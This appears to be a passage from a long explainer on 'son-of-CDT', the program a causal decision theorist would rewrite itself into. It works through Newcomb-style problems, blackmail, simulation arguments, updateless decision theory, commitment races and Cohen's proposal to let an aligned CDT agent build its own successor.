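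If the clause is sometimes included and sometimes left out, it is less clear that "son-of-CDT" names one particular program. In an earlier LessWrong thread, before the successor had a name, a commenter worked out in a few minutes that a CDT agent would become something that was neither CDT nor timeless decision theory. It would cooperate with agents whose behaviour had some causal link to its modified code, but not with agents that had no such link. The commenter thought enough agents would adopt this algorithm for it to deserve a name. Yudkowsky wasn't sure, because he doubted that anything outside human philosophy would follow CDT in the first place.

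By 2018 Yudkowsky was using the name "son-of-CDT", and he defended the idea against Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, in a Facebook discussion. He said that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, that CDT agents should build it "in a pretty convergent way", and that its properties are as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen disagreed. He said the successor "could be literally anything", because what a CDT agent would build depends on its surroundings, such as the sort of adversaries it is likely to meet.

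Cohen explained his reasons more fully in a post on the Alignment Forum. He argued that once code affects the world in ways other than through the acts it selects, the best code depends on the details. For example, some agents might hold a grudge against certain programs, and a CDT agent would take that into account when choosing what to become. Cohen therefore expects no neat formula for the successor, and defines it as whatever program makes the best use of the available hardware and energy. A reader of the post pointed out that this holds only if "best" means best in its causal consequences. By the standards of LDT, the program a CDT agent builds is often not the best.

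The successor could be as strange as an agent that chooses alphabetically. On Arbital, a character called Upsilon runs a version of Newcomb's problem that rewards such agents. "One-boxing" comes before "two-boxing", but an agent who one-boxes for any reason other than alphabetical order gets an empty box. A CDT agent that expects Upsilon to read its new code therefore has a reason to rewrite itself to choose alphabetically.

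A CDT agent would be unwise to choose alphabetically in every decision. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would do terribly at nearly everything else, and it would never repair itself. As Arbital notes, Alphabetical Decision Theory recommends keeping itself because its name comes before Causal and Logical. A careful CDT agent would install alphabetical choice for Upsilon's game alone. Yudkowsky described such a patch in his 2010 paper on timeless decision theory. In his example, a superintelligence threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks between two boxes alphabetically, without calculating the consequences. The agent can save her by adding an exception to its code that covers a single hour one morning in 2109.

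The successor also depends on what the agent values. An agent that values causal reasoning for its own sake, more than any sum Omega could offer, will keep CDT.

Yudkowsky and Cohen are partly talking about different things. "The program that CDT would install" is as definite as CDT, but it picks out different programs for agents with different expectations, just as "the tallest person in the room" picks out different people in different rooms. Cohen is right that no single piece of code fits the description everywhere, but Yudkowsky is also right that the description isn't arbitrary and that the programs it picks out behave alike over a wide range of circumstances. Arbital's wording is more cautious than Yudkowsky's: logical decision theorists think "in general" that the algorithm works out to LDT about correlations formed after the rewrite and CDT about those formed before.

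His qualification that son-of-CDT is only as well defined as CDT also matters. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified, because an accurate description of an agent contains transistors or neurons but no single node labelled "the agent's act". They think it might become hard to identify the act if, for example, the agent spread itself over several machines. The successor inherits this vagueness, and even the $49 million depended on how one draws the causal graph.

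### Problems that reward only behaviour

To get a stable answer, people who write about the successor usually consider only "fair" problems, in which other parties respond only to what an agent does or would do. Upsilon's game is unfair because her rule refers to alphabetical order. Another Arbital character, Omicron, also plays an unfair game, since he hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Omega's game is fair because she looks only at which boxes you will take. Nozick's original version wasn't quite fair, since his predictor left the box empty for anyone she expected to decide by tossing a coin. In Arbital's preferred version, she can predict the coin.

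The restriction is reasonable if you want to know how good a method of choosing is, since Omicron's sledgehammer doesn't count against CDT. But for an agent deciding what to become, the sledgehammer is as good a reason as any other. Cohen therefore doubts the value of research that treats unfair problems as if they didn't exist. He has a point about prediction, because to predict what a particular CDT agent would turn itself into, you need to know about the Omicrons it expects to meet.

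According to Arbital, each decision theory has its own standard for a fair problem. Under CDT, a problem is fair if your results depend only on your physical act, and CDT agents do as well as anybody on such problems. Functional decision theory (FDT) also allows results to depend on how you would behave in any situation, including ones that never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower test, in which the outcome may depend only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, but they admit that they can't yet state it exactly. If somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win, even though the punisher looks only at behaviour.

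Whether the CDT agent keeps the exception clause can depend on which test we use, the narrow or the wide. On the narrow test, the successor's handling of a 6am scan brings rewards only in the problem that the scan belongs to, and two-boxing there is worth an extra $1,000. On the wide test, it may also bring rewards from outside that problem. Suppose a collector reads the new code at 8am and pays $5,000 to any program that would take only the opaque box against a 6am scan. The payment is an effect of the rewrite, so one-boxing on the old scan is now worth f × $1,000,000 + $5,000, and two-boxing f × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The CDT agent therefore leaves the clause out to get the collector's money, while still believing that nothing it writes can affect what is in the opaque box. If Omega foresaw the collector's offer at 6am, the million is probably in the box as well.

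## What does the rewritten agent still lose?

Unless somebody like the collector pays it to do otherwise, the successor keeps the exception clause, so it acts as if it cannot influence what people learned about it before the rewrite. As a result, it usually loses the million in Newcomb's problem with a 6am scan. It can lose far more to the blackmailing researcher. Soares and Fallenstein describe two versions of his scheme, and a rewrite protects the agent against only one of them.

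### Blackmail with the new code and with the old

In both versions, the researcher threatens the agent with a virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day of its release. He can predict an AI system perfectly from its source code, and the versions differ in which code he has read.

In the first version, Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher studies the code that the agent is actually running. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the code, so he releases the virus and collects. He would not have released it if he had seen that the agent would refuse to pay.

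A rewrite prevents this if it comes before the researcher copies the agent's code. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7am and he copies the code at 8am. He will release the virus if the code would pay, which costs the agent $100 million, and give up at no cost to the agent if it would refuse. The agent would therefore spend almost $100 million to be able to rewrite itself to refuse. Even if he sometimes released the virus by mistake against an agent that would refuse, refusing would still cost less on average as long as the chance of this was below two thirds.

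In the second version, Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original code. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can still install a patch that makes it refuse. He knows this and allows for it in his prediction. Whether the agent should install the patch depends on how it thinks about the instance of itself that the researcher imagines running the old code. Let r be the agent's probability that he will release the virus.

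| | Causal reasoning | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| How the imagined instance decides about the patch | Independently of the agent | In the same way as the agent |
| Chance of release if the agent installs the patch | r | 0 |
| Chance of release if it declines the patch | r | 1 |
| Expected loss with the patch | r × $150 million | Nothing |
| Expected loss without the patch | r × $100 million | $100 million |
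| Conclusion | Decline, because the patch costs r × $50 million | Install, because the patch saves $100 million |

The causal argument has the same form as the argument for two-boxing. If the imagined instance installs the patch, the researcher will stay away whatever the agent does, so installing the patch gains the agent nothing. If the instance declines it, the virus will come whatever the agent does, and the agent is better off still being able to pay. So the agent declines the patch, the researcher foresees this, and the agent loses $100 million.

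The left-hand column also shows why such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid the patch. With r at 1, that seems to leave it $1 million ahead. It then pays the researcher as well and is down $149 million, almost as much as the virus would have cost it. Self-knowledge makes this worse, because the more the agent is inclined to decline, the more reason it has to expect the imagined instance to decline too, which raises r and makes the patch look more expensive. Only an agent that is certain it won't face blackmail is indifferent to the patch.

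Rewriting sooner doesn't help. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent would decline the patch even if somebody offered it before the researcher had the code, because he will get the agent's original code, which no rewrite can change. A causal decision theorist denies that the agent makes a mistake, since it can't prevent the release and it limits the damage. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, uses blackmail to illustrate the usual view that being irrational can sometimes be an advantage.

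The successor can still resist some kinds of extortion by people who have read its old code. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real may send a message asking for $100 million. He sends it only if there is no scandal and he expects the agent to pay, or there is one and he expects it to refuse. An evidential reasoner pays, because among agents who get the message, only those who pay have no scandal. The researcher can therefore collect from it 99.6% of the time. The successor refuses whichever version of its code he has read, since paying would do nothing about the scandal. It gives in only when paying would prevent harm.

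### Copies and coin tosses

The successor loses less to copies made before the rewrite than to the blackmailer, but the loss grows with the number of copies. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people each choose, without communicating, between adding $2 to everybody else's payoff and taking $5 for themselves. If all cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. Oesterheld then imagines Omega telling an agent that she will copy it tonight to fill the other 19 places, with payoffs a thousand times higher. A CDT agent that commits this evening to cooperating gets $38,000. If Omega made the copies last night, a commitment this evening has no effect on them, so the agent defects and gets $5,000.

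Some of the copies may be older than the rewrite and some newer. Each player's choice benefits all the others equally, so the successor can't cooperate with the newer copies alone. If k of the other 19 are newer, cooperative code earns the successor $2,000 from each of them and costs it the $5,000, so it cooperates when k is at least three. The older copies then benefit too, though they weren't counted in the calculation. If k is two or less, the successor defects against everyone. A causal decision theorist sees nothing wrong with that, because the rewrite can't affect what the older copies do.

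Counterfactual mugging, which Oesterheld also discusses, involves a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Someone who commits before the toss to paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The successor pays if Omega bases her prediction on its new code. If she uses a 6am scan, the successor counts only the 50% chance of losing $100, so it refuses and forgoes the expected $4,950.

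The successor can also lose here because of what its parent knew. A toss before 7am does no harm if the agent hasn't seen the result, because the formula for the successor uses the agent's probabilities at the rewrite, when heads still has a probability of one half. If the agent saw tails at 6:59, heads has a probability of zero, and the agent will install code that refuses to pay for that toss, even though Omega is about to read the code. The causalist again denies that this is a mistake, since by then paying the $100 would gain nothing. Even an evidential reasoner who has seen tails would keep the money.

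### Correlations without a common cause

A clone made at 6am shares the agent's program because it was copied at 6am, so an agent that had rewritten itself at 5am would have avoided the loss. But some agents are alike even though no earlier event made them so. Suppose two alien species, so far apart that no signal has ever passed between them, each build an AI. The AIs spread outwards, meet, and have to play a Prisoner's Dilemma before either can examine the other. If their programs reason the same way about this problem, they will make the same move, just as calculators from two unconnected factories give the same answer to a sum.

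Neither AI could ever have affected the other's program, so neither has a causal reason to install code that cooperates. Both successors defect and get 1 each, though both would have got 2 by cooperating. Rewriting earlier would not have helped, which is a difficulty for attempts to extend the fix by moving the rewrite back in time. If the AIs could read each other's code before playing, each one's move could depend on the other's rewrite, and a successor would have a causal reason to cooperate with anyone whose cooperation depended on its own.

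How much the successor loses depends on how closely the programs match. If the two AIs make the same move with probability m, an evidential reasoner expects 2m from cooperating and m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m from defecting, so it cooperates only if m is above three quarters. Below that, it defects too, and the successor does no worse. Oesterheld finds it hard to state general principles for how the decisions of different agents correlate, and suspects there is no simple solution. A causal decision theorist doesn't need such principles, because causal decision theory recommends defecting even when m is 1.

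Voting raises the same problem among people. Suppose that 1,000 people on the same side would each give up $20 worth of time to vote, and that a win is worth $500 to each of them. Suppose also that they reason so similarly that they will all vote or all stay at home, and that their votes would settle the election. Each is then $480 better off if they all vote. But a causal reasoner considers only the chance that her own vote is decisive. She votes if that chance is above 4%, which it almost never is in an electorate of that size, so she stays at home.

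The rewritten agent still ignores some similarities that develop after the rewrite, because it takes another agent's choice into account only if that choice is partly an effect of its new rule. Suppose a woman adopts this rule on her twentieth birthday and spends the following summer with a friend, by the end of which they think alike about voting. If the friend picked up her way of thinking, the friend's vote is partly an effect of her new rule, so she takes it into account. If both of them picked it up from the same book, the friend would have voted the same way whatever rule the woman had adopted, so she ignores the resemblance even though it developed after the rewrite. She also ignores whatever they share from a common childhood.

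Among people, the loss may be small. When Hofstadter tried a version of his game on friends and colleagues for a 1983 article in *Scientific American*, fourteen defected and six cooperated, so even they didn't all reason alike. Oesterheld thinks such correlations rarely matter between people on Earth, where ordinary causal influence is usually more important. The causalist denies that staying at home is a mistake, however alike the voters are.

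Oesterheld's main concern is with agents in parts of the universe, or of a multiverse, that we cannot affect. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering and live somewhere that has little of it left. You can add 1 unit to what you value, or 100 units to what some distant art-lover values. She lives where there is little left to do for art but plenty of suffering she could easily relieve, so she faces the same choice in reverse. If your choosing to help her raises the probability that she helps you by more than one percentage point, helping her is worth it, since 1% of 100 is 1. A causal reasoner treats the increase as zero and takes the 1 unit.

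No rewrite will change this, because the distant agent doesn't descend from your code and will never read it. Oesterheld accepts that a CDT agent's commitments wouldn't extend to her, but notes a partial exception. Under the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, so near-copies of an agent keep appearing after it rewrites itself. A causal reasoner who believes this has reason to commit to cooperating with those copies. Someone who thinks most of what matters lies beyond our causal reach may consider the remaining loss the largest of all, while a causal decision theorist denies that it is a loss.

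### The seller with two boxes

In all these cases, the successor misses a gain or pays to avoid something worse. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a buyer who could walk away at no cost but chooses a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, so he loses an average of $0.25 ($1 − 0.25 × $3).

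A causal reasoner buys anyway. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted that he would buy the first box, the second box or neither. He then thinks the first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. He may keep changing his mind about which box to buy, since settling on one makes the other seem more likely to be full, but walking away never looks best to him. Once he has paid, he believes, as the seller does, that his box is probably empty.

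Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller's accuracy can be below 75%, as long as it is above 50% and she adjusts the prize. At 55%, she could offer $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would value the box more likely to contain the prize at $0.05 or more above its price, and the seller would make an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.05, per sale.

Whether a rewrite protects the buyer depends on when he makes it. Suppose the seller reads the buyer's code and fills the boxes on Sunday, then makes the offer on Tuesday. If the buyer rewrites himself on Saturday, his new code affects her prediction. He then expects to lose $0.25 with code that buys either box and nothing with code that buys neither, so he installs the second kind. He would do even better by letting a coin choose the box if she couldn't predict the toss, unless she left both boxes empty for anyone she expected to toss one.

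If he rewrites himself on Monday, the boxes have already been filled or left empty. Code that buys the box more likely to be full looks at least $0.50 better to him than code that buys nothing, for the same reason that buying would look better on Tuesday. He therefore installs code that buys, and loses $0.25 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a version in which the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer who can't commit himself in advance expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays to cancel. He loses $0.20 for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

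| When the buyer can rewrite himself | What he does | His average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Pays on Monday to cancel the sale | −$0.20 |
| On Saturday, before the prediction | Refuses both offers | $0 |
| On Monday, after the prediction | Refuses to cancel, then buys a box | −$0.25 |

The buyer is five cents worse off on average if he can rewrite himself on Monday. Without that ability, he predicts Tuesday's purchase instead of choosing it, and he expects to lose money on it. With it, he chooses the purchase on Monday and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, so the same purchase looks profitable. The causalist can deny that either choice is a mistake, because the buyer had good reason for each when he made it. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss this reply and reject it.

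## Can the fix be extended to predictions made before the rewrite?

The buyer who rewrites himself on Monday would have lost nothing if he had done it on Saturday, so perhaps he should act as if he had and walk away on Tuesday. He would do so if he followed Meacham's 2010 procedure, under which an agent acts the way it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to acting.

### Acting on commitments you never made

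The formula for the successor evaluates policies as of the rewrite. This procedure evaluates them as of an earlier time, but the calculation is still causal. Suppose an agent gets its code editor at 7am but reasons as if it had chosen its code at 5am. A scan made at 6am is then an effect of the imagined choice, so the agent takes one box and can expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. For the same reason, two clones made at 6am cooperate and get 2 each.

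But CDT gives the agent no reason to think this way. At 7am the agent knows that it didn't rewrite itself at 5am, and the exception clause is still worth $1,000 to it. The procedure adds to CDT the principle that you should keep the commitments you would have made, and a CDT agent would accept that principle only for predictions its acceptance could affect.

It is also unclear how far back to go. An agent that reasons as of 5am still takes both boxes if the predictor scanned it at 4am. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who works from your DNA at birth. A causal reasoner who reasons as of any time after birth would still commit to two-boxing, because the commitment couldn't change their genes. To reach one-boxing, they would have to reason as of a time before their birth and imagine choosing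 their genes. A LessWrong commenter went further and proposed doing whatever a CDT agent would have committed to if it could magically have done so before the universe began.

Reasoning from a time before anyone existed covers every scan anyone could make, but since nobody had beliefs then, you have to decide which probabilities the imagined agent uses. Suppose Omega says that if Napoleon had won at Waterloo, she would have given you $10,000, provided you were the sort of person who would pay her $100 after learning that he lost. If you reason as of 1814 and think the battle could go either way, you pay. If you reason as of any date since the battle, you keep your money. An earlier standpoint covers more predictions but requires you to ignore more of what you know.

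Soares replied to the commenter that the patch works only when the correlation comes from a causal event in the past. Two clones have such an event, the copying, but the two alien AIs built out of each other's reach do not. The commenter thought the alien AIs should defect, but he agreed that an AI should certainly cooperate if it discovered that its opponent happened to have identical source code. If the match is a coincidence, no earlier commitment by either AI would have brought it about, so cooperation doesn't follow from his own rule.

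### Updateless causal decision theory

An agent can also ignore what it has observed without imagining an earlier rewrite. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define this precisely. They add a node to the causal graph for the agent's decision rule, which determines how it responds to each observation. Ordinary CDT picks the act d with the highest value of

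E[U | do(D = d), observations],

and updateless CDT picks the rule π with the highest value of

E[U | do(rule = π)].

Unlike the first formula, the second intervenes on the rule instead of the act and leaves out the observations. Both differences matter. An agent that chose a rule but still took into account that it could see the million would take the thousand as well.

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem without any rewrite, even when both boxes are transparent, because the graph for each problem has an arrow from the agent's rule to the prediction. But updateless CDT defects against its twin. MacDermott and colleagues draw the twins' shared source code as a common cause of two rules, one for each twin, so intervening on one twin's rule doesn't change the other's. Ignoring observations doesn't help, because neither twin has observed anything that matters.

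The same thing happens in Retro Blackmail. The agent's rule and the rule of the instance the researcher imagines both come from the original code, and neither causes the other, so updateless CDT still declines the patch and pays. To refuse to pay, it would have to imagine choosing the original code before anyone wrote it.

### What if you are the simulation?

Another way to cover earlier predictions is to question whether they are earlier. Neal's exception for nearly perfect predictors, which the first section mentioned, rests on the thought that such a predictor must simulate you. Scott Aaronson had suggested something similar in 2005. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, sets out the order of events, as the post describes it:

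1. Omega scans agent A and creates a simulated copy, agent B.
2. She puts B in front of simulated boxes and tells it that she has already made her prediction.
3. B chooses, and she fills or empties the real box accordingly.
4. A chooses between the real boxes.

Only B's choice causes the prediction, and no choice influences the past. But neither A nor B can tell which one it is, so each has to allow for the possibility that its choice determines what is in the real box.

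Suppose Omega scanned the agent at 6am and predicts its behavior by running the scan forward. At 7am in the simulation, the simulated agent gets a code editor and decides whether to write the exception clause. An agent making this decision can't rule out that it is the simulated one. If it is, leaving the clause out causes Omega to fill the real box.

Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose for now that the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. If it is the simulation, one-boxing gains the real agent $1,000,000. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. So it should one-box when

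s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is true when s is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. At even odds, one-boxing is better by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500, the figure that Cooper and colleagues also give. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about transparent boxes: even a small probability of being simulated is enough, because one-boxing in the simulation multiplies the final payoff by 1,000.

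The argument also works for a coin toss whose result the agent has already seen. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on tails, and on heads pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails. Omega finds out who would have paid by simulating them seeing tails, so an agent that sees tails may be in that simulation. If the agent gives this a probability of one half, agreeing to pay is worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 more than refusing. Without the simulation argument, a CDT agent would not pay, even if it could rewrite itself after seeing tails.

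In Retro Blackmail, the agent may be the instance that the researcher imagines. Suppose it expects the other instance to decline the patch. If it is the imagined one, installing the patch prevents the virus and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real one, the virus is coming anyway and the patch costs $50 million. The agent should install the patch when s × $100 million > (1 − s) × $50 million, which means s must be above one third. This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem, but an agent that thinks the odds are even would meet it.

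### What the simulation has to care about

All these calculations assume that the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. The student admits in the post that this may be where the argument fails. Omega will presumably switch the simulation off once the simulated agent has chosen, so a simulated agent that cares only about itself has nothing to gain either way. The real agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. An agent that cares only about itself and doesn't know whether it is simulated should therefore two-box, whatever s is.

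In Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent needs to care only a little about the real agent. If it values each of the real agent's dollars at a fraction w of a dollar of its own, then at even odds of being either one, it should one-box when w is above 0.001. But uncertainty about who you are doesn't help two selfish copies cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whichever copy you are, defecting gains you 1, and the gain from the other's cooperation doesn't depend causally on what you do.

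The predictor may use the agent's DNA, reports from people who know the agent, or a statistical model instead of a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that whether something counts as the agent depends only on how it behaves. This brings the argument close to LDT, but they note that in their approach the agent influences either its physical choice or the prediction, without knowing which, while in LDT it influences both at once.

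### How far the simulation argument generalises

It isn't obvious what s should be when the predictor is imperfect, as most are. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. On heads she decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails she simulates the agent and uses the simulation's choice as her prediction. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether someone is woken once or twice and she can't tell the wakings apart. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half, which makes s one quarter. "Thirders" give equal credence to each of the three situations the agent might be in, which makes s one third. Both values are far above 0.1%.

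The choice of rule matters when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent only 0.15% of the time, and so is right 50.075% of the time. Before the game starts, a policy of one-boxing is worth adopting, because it adds $1,500 to the expected contents of the box and costs $1,000. A thirder's s is about 0.15%, so she compares a gain of $1,498 with a loss of $999 and takes one box. A halfer's s is 0.075%, so she compares a gain of $750 with a loss of $999 and takes both.

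Thirding always agrees with the best advance policy in simple cases like this one. Cooper and colleagues ask whether this holds for Newcomb-like problems in general. They let any part of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, depend on the agent's policy through a mathematical function, whether or not anybody runs a simulation. They extend thirding so that the agent gives more credence to being a part of the world that responds more strongly to small changes in its policy. They prove that if the function is differentiable (roughly, it has no jumps or corners), CDT endorses the best advance policy, meaning that an agent that expects to follow the policy sees no causal gain in departing from it. The best policy here is the one you would be gladdest to learn you had, which is the evidential sense of "best".

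The result is weaker than it sounds, because CDT may endorse other policies too. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, and the twin has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time. Theodora's choice each time depends on Dorothea's probability of cooperating, as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and usually followed the majority. Dorothea therefore gives a credence of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. CDT endorses three policies for her:

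| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best one available to Dorothea, and the middle one is the worst. If she expects to follow the worst policy, she has no causal reason to change. So this version of CDT can justify the best policy but doesn't direct her to it.

The proof also fails when a small change in policy produces a sudden change in the world. For example, Nozick's original predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who would choose at random, so it treats someone 99.9% likely to take one box very differently from someone certain to. Cooper and colleagues prove that if such jumps are allowed, there is at least one problem where CDT can't endorse the best policy under any reasonable rule for deciding who you might be. They count a rule as reasonable if it gives some credence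 to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in situations that can't arise.

### Rewriting before you have thought

A third approach starts from the agent's limited computing power. An updateless agent chooses its policy without using its observations, but it can also learn mathematical facts by calculating. Suppose Omega bases her offer on whether the millionth digit of π is even instead of on a coin flip. The agent can't ignore the digit if it calculates it while choosing its policy.

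In 2016 the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed giving the part of the agent that chooses the policy very little computing power. Any fact too hard for it to calculate then counts as an observation, and the policy it picks is a program for the agent to run when it has more power. He noticed that this also describes a weak agent that rewrites itself and later becomes stronger, since the early agent chooses what the later one will run before either knows the digit. So for an agent that gains computing power over time, the updateless version of X is the same as "son of X", the program that an agent following X would install.

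The digit then works like a coin toss. An agent that rewrites itself before calculating the digit installs code that pays, but if it calculates first and finds that it would have to pay, it installs code that refuses. So an agent that rewrites itself early has to make exceptions for fewer earlier facts.

But Garrabrant's argument leaves open which theory the weak agent uses to choose. If it uses CDT, the result is an updateless CDT, which still takes both boxes when the prediction is based on a scan made before the rewrite. Vladimir Nesov raised this in reply, adding that it was even less clear how self-modification deals with uncertainty about calculations. Rewriting sooner means fewer predictions are made before the rewrite, but the successor still treats those predictions the same way.

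### A race to commit

Wei Dai, who had proposed something similar in 2011, replied that somebody has to decide how long the weak agent may think. If it has too little time, its beliefs about mathematics will be poor and it may choose a terrible policy. If it has too much, it will learn things it would have been better off ignoring, including other agents' commitments.

Suppose two agents each name a sum from $0 to $10, and each receives what it named if the total is no more than $10. If the first commits to $9 and the second works this out before committing, the second does best to name $1. If the second had committed to $9 first, without thinking about its opponent, the opponent might have given way instead. If both commit to $9 without thinking, both get nothing. Dai therefore expected an arms race in which each builder gives its AI less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that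 it can commit before the others.

Others have since called this a commitment race. One writer argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid it by not modelling its rivals until it had committed, but in April 2025 reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The writer then claimed only that the scheme might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. Garrabrant's response to Dai was to leave the thinking time as an adjustable setting and try to prove that the agent does well if the setting is high enough. He conceded that this doesn't solve the problem.

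### What has been proved

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove that updateless agents would keep their own design. They say a design "tiles" if it is, roughly, reflectively stable, which CDT is not. They call their theorems mathematical sketches.

The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. The theorem assumes that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any policy that involves a rewrite, another policy produces the same behaviour without one, and so does just as well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The paper treats this result as unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

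Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that chooses one response at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and at the second press it knows which press it is on but has forgotten what it pressed first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects that it pressed red the first time, it presses red again. The theorem has to assume that such failures don't happen. It also assumes that each rewrite changes only one response, and that the agent can estimate how good its future choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

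These agents judge a policy by what they would expect on learning that they followed it, so they are evidential rather than causal. They can already take one box when the prediction comes from an old scan. The simplest proof would also work for a causal agent that chose its whole policy at once, if the same assumption held for interventions. The proof would then show that the successor has no motive to change, but the successor would still keep its exception clause.

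None of the theorems covers an agent like the one in Garrabrant's argument, who is unsure about mathematics and grows more capable. Demski and colleagues say that such an agent's starting beliefs would be terrible, since it hasn't had time to make them coherent, and that acting on commitments based on them would be questionable. They want the agent to defer to its early beliefs only when there is something to gain.

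They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Omega asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives you $100 if it lands tails and you would have paid on heads. She first shows you some practice tosses. If she considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should learn from them and pay when the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to make an agent treat its own calculations this way, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. Demski and Martín Soto tried in 2023, but the 2025 paper calls the resulting version of UDT not very good, and they proved no theorem about whether it would keep itself. Demski and colleagues also list further conditions on the agent's beliefs and conjecture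 that some version of them would be enough.

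## Is it safe to build a causal reasoner and let it rewrite itself?

Nobody has yet written down an updateless agent that designers could build and expect to keep its own design. Michael Cohen, who doubted that a CDT agent's successor would be any particular program, thinks designers don't need to wait for such an agent. He proposes building an aligned CDT agent, one with the goals its designers want it to have, and letting it write its own replacement.

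### Cohen's proposal

Cohen considers a designer writing code for an agent that receives observations and chooses actions. She can write down what she wants the agent to achieve. Cohen argues that if her choice of code affects the world only through the actions the code selects, she can do no better than to build a CDT agent. If the code also affects the world in other ways, for example because a predictor reads it, the best code depends on facts that she may not know.

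A capable CDT agent can find out those facts. It may conclude that a different program would make better use of its computer, and then write that program, start it and shut itself off. Cohen finds the term "self-modify" confusing, since an agent can only cause other agents to exist and switch itself off. By his definition the new program is son-of-CDT, so a designer who wants the best program only has to run a CDT agent. On this view the agent takes over the designer's job, with the same goals, the same way of judging programs and much better information.

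Cohen also prefers CDT for the practical reason that nobody has fully defined an agent that runs functional decision theory (FDT). In 2018 he told Yudkowsky that an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent would turn out well for humanity with more than 99% probability. He suggested that researchers move from decision theory to other problems, such as how to give an AI goals about its environment.

A reader objected that the designer should consider the logical consequences of her choice of code as well as the causal ones. Cohen answered that the two should be the same in practice, because people designing a real AI don't seem to be in a strange decision problem. The reader thought they might be, because other people could run the AI's code during its development to predict what it will do, and the AI might be able to cooperate with agents far beyond its reach.

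### Losses that the agent doesn't count

Cohen accepts that a CDT agent will do badly in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy for as long as it is running. He doesn't mind, because he expects a better agent to replace it soon, after which the first agent's behavior won't matter. This is reasonable for losses that end when the first agent does, but the successor will fix only what a causal reasoner counts as a loss.

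The reader's main example is cooperation with distant agents, which a causal reasoner can't bring about by rewriting itself. The reader believes that most of the value we could create lies in parts of a multiverse that we can't causally affect. On that view, Cohen's plan gives up nearly all the value we could create as soon as the designers switch the agent on.

Cohen replied that we should first work out how to avoid destroying the world we live in, and denied that there is anything to lose. He said that changing your decision procedure is an action like any other, and that actions have only causal consequences. A person who adopts FDT changes which algorithm her brain runs, but not what any algorithm outputs, which is a matter of mathematics. Cohen asked which axioms his opponents hoped to change. He thought that perhaps 0.1% of AI safety resources should go towards the possibility, and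 that even this seemed high.

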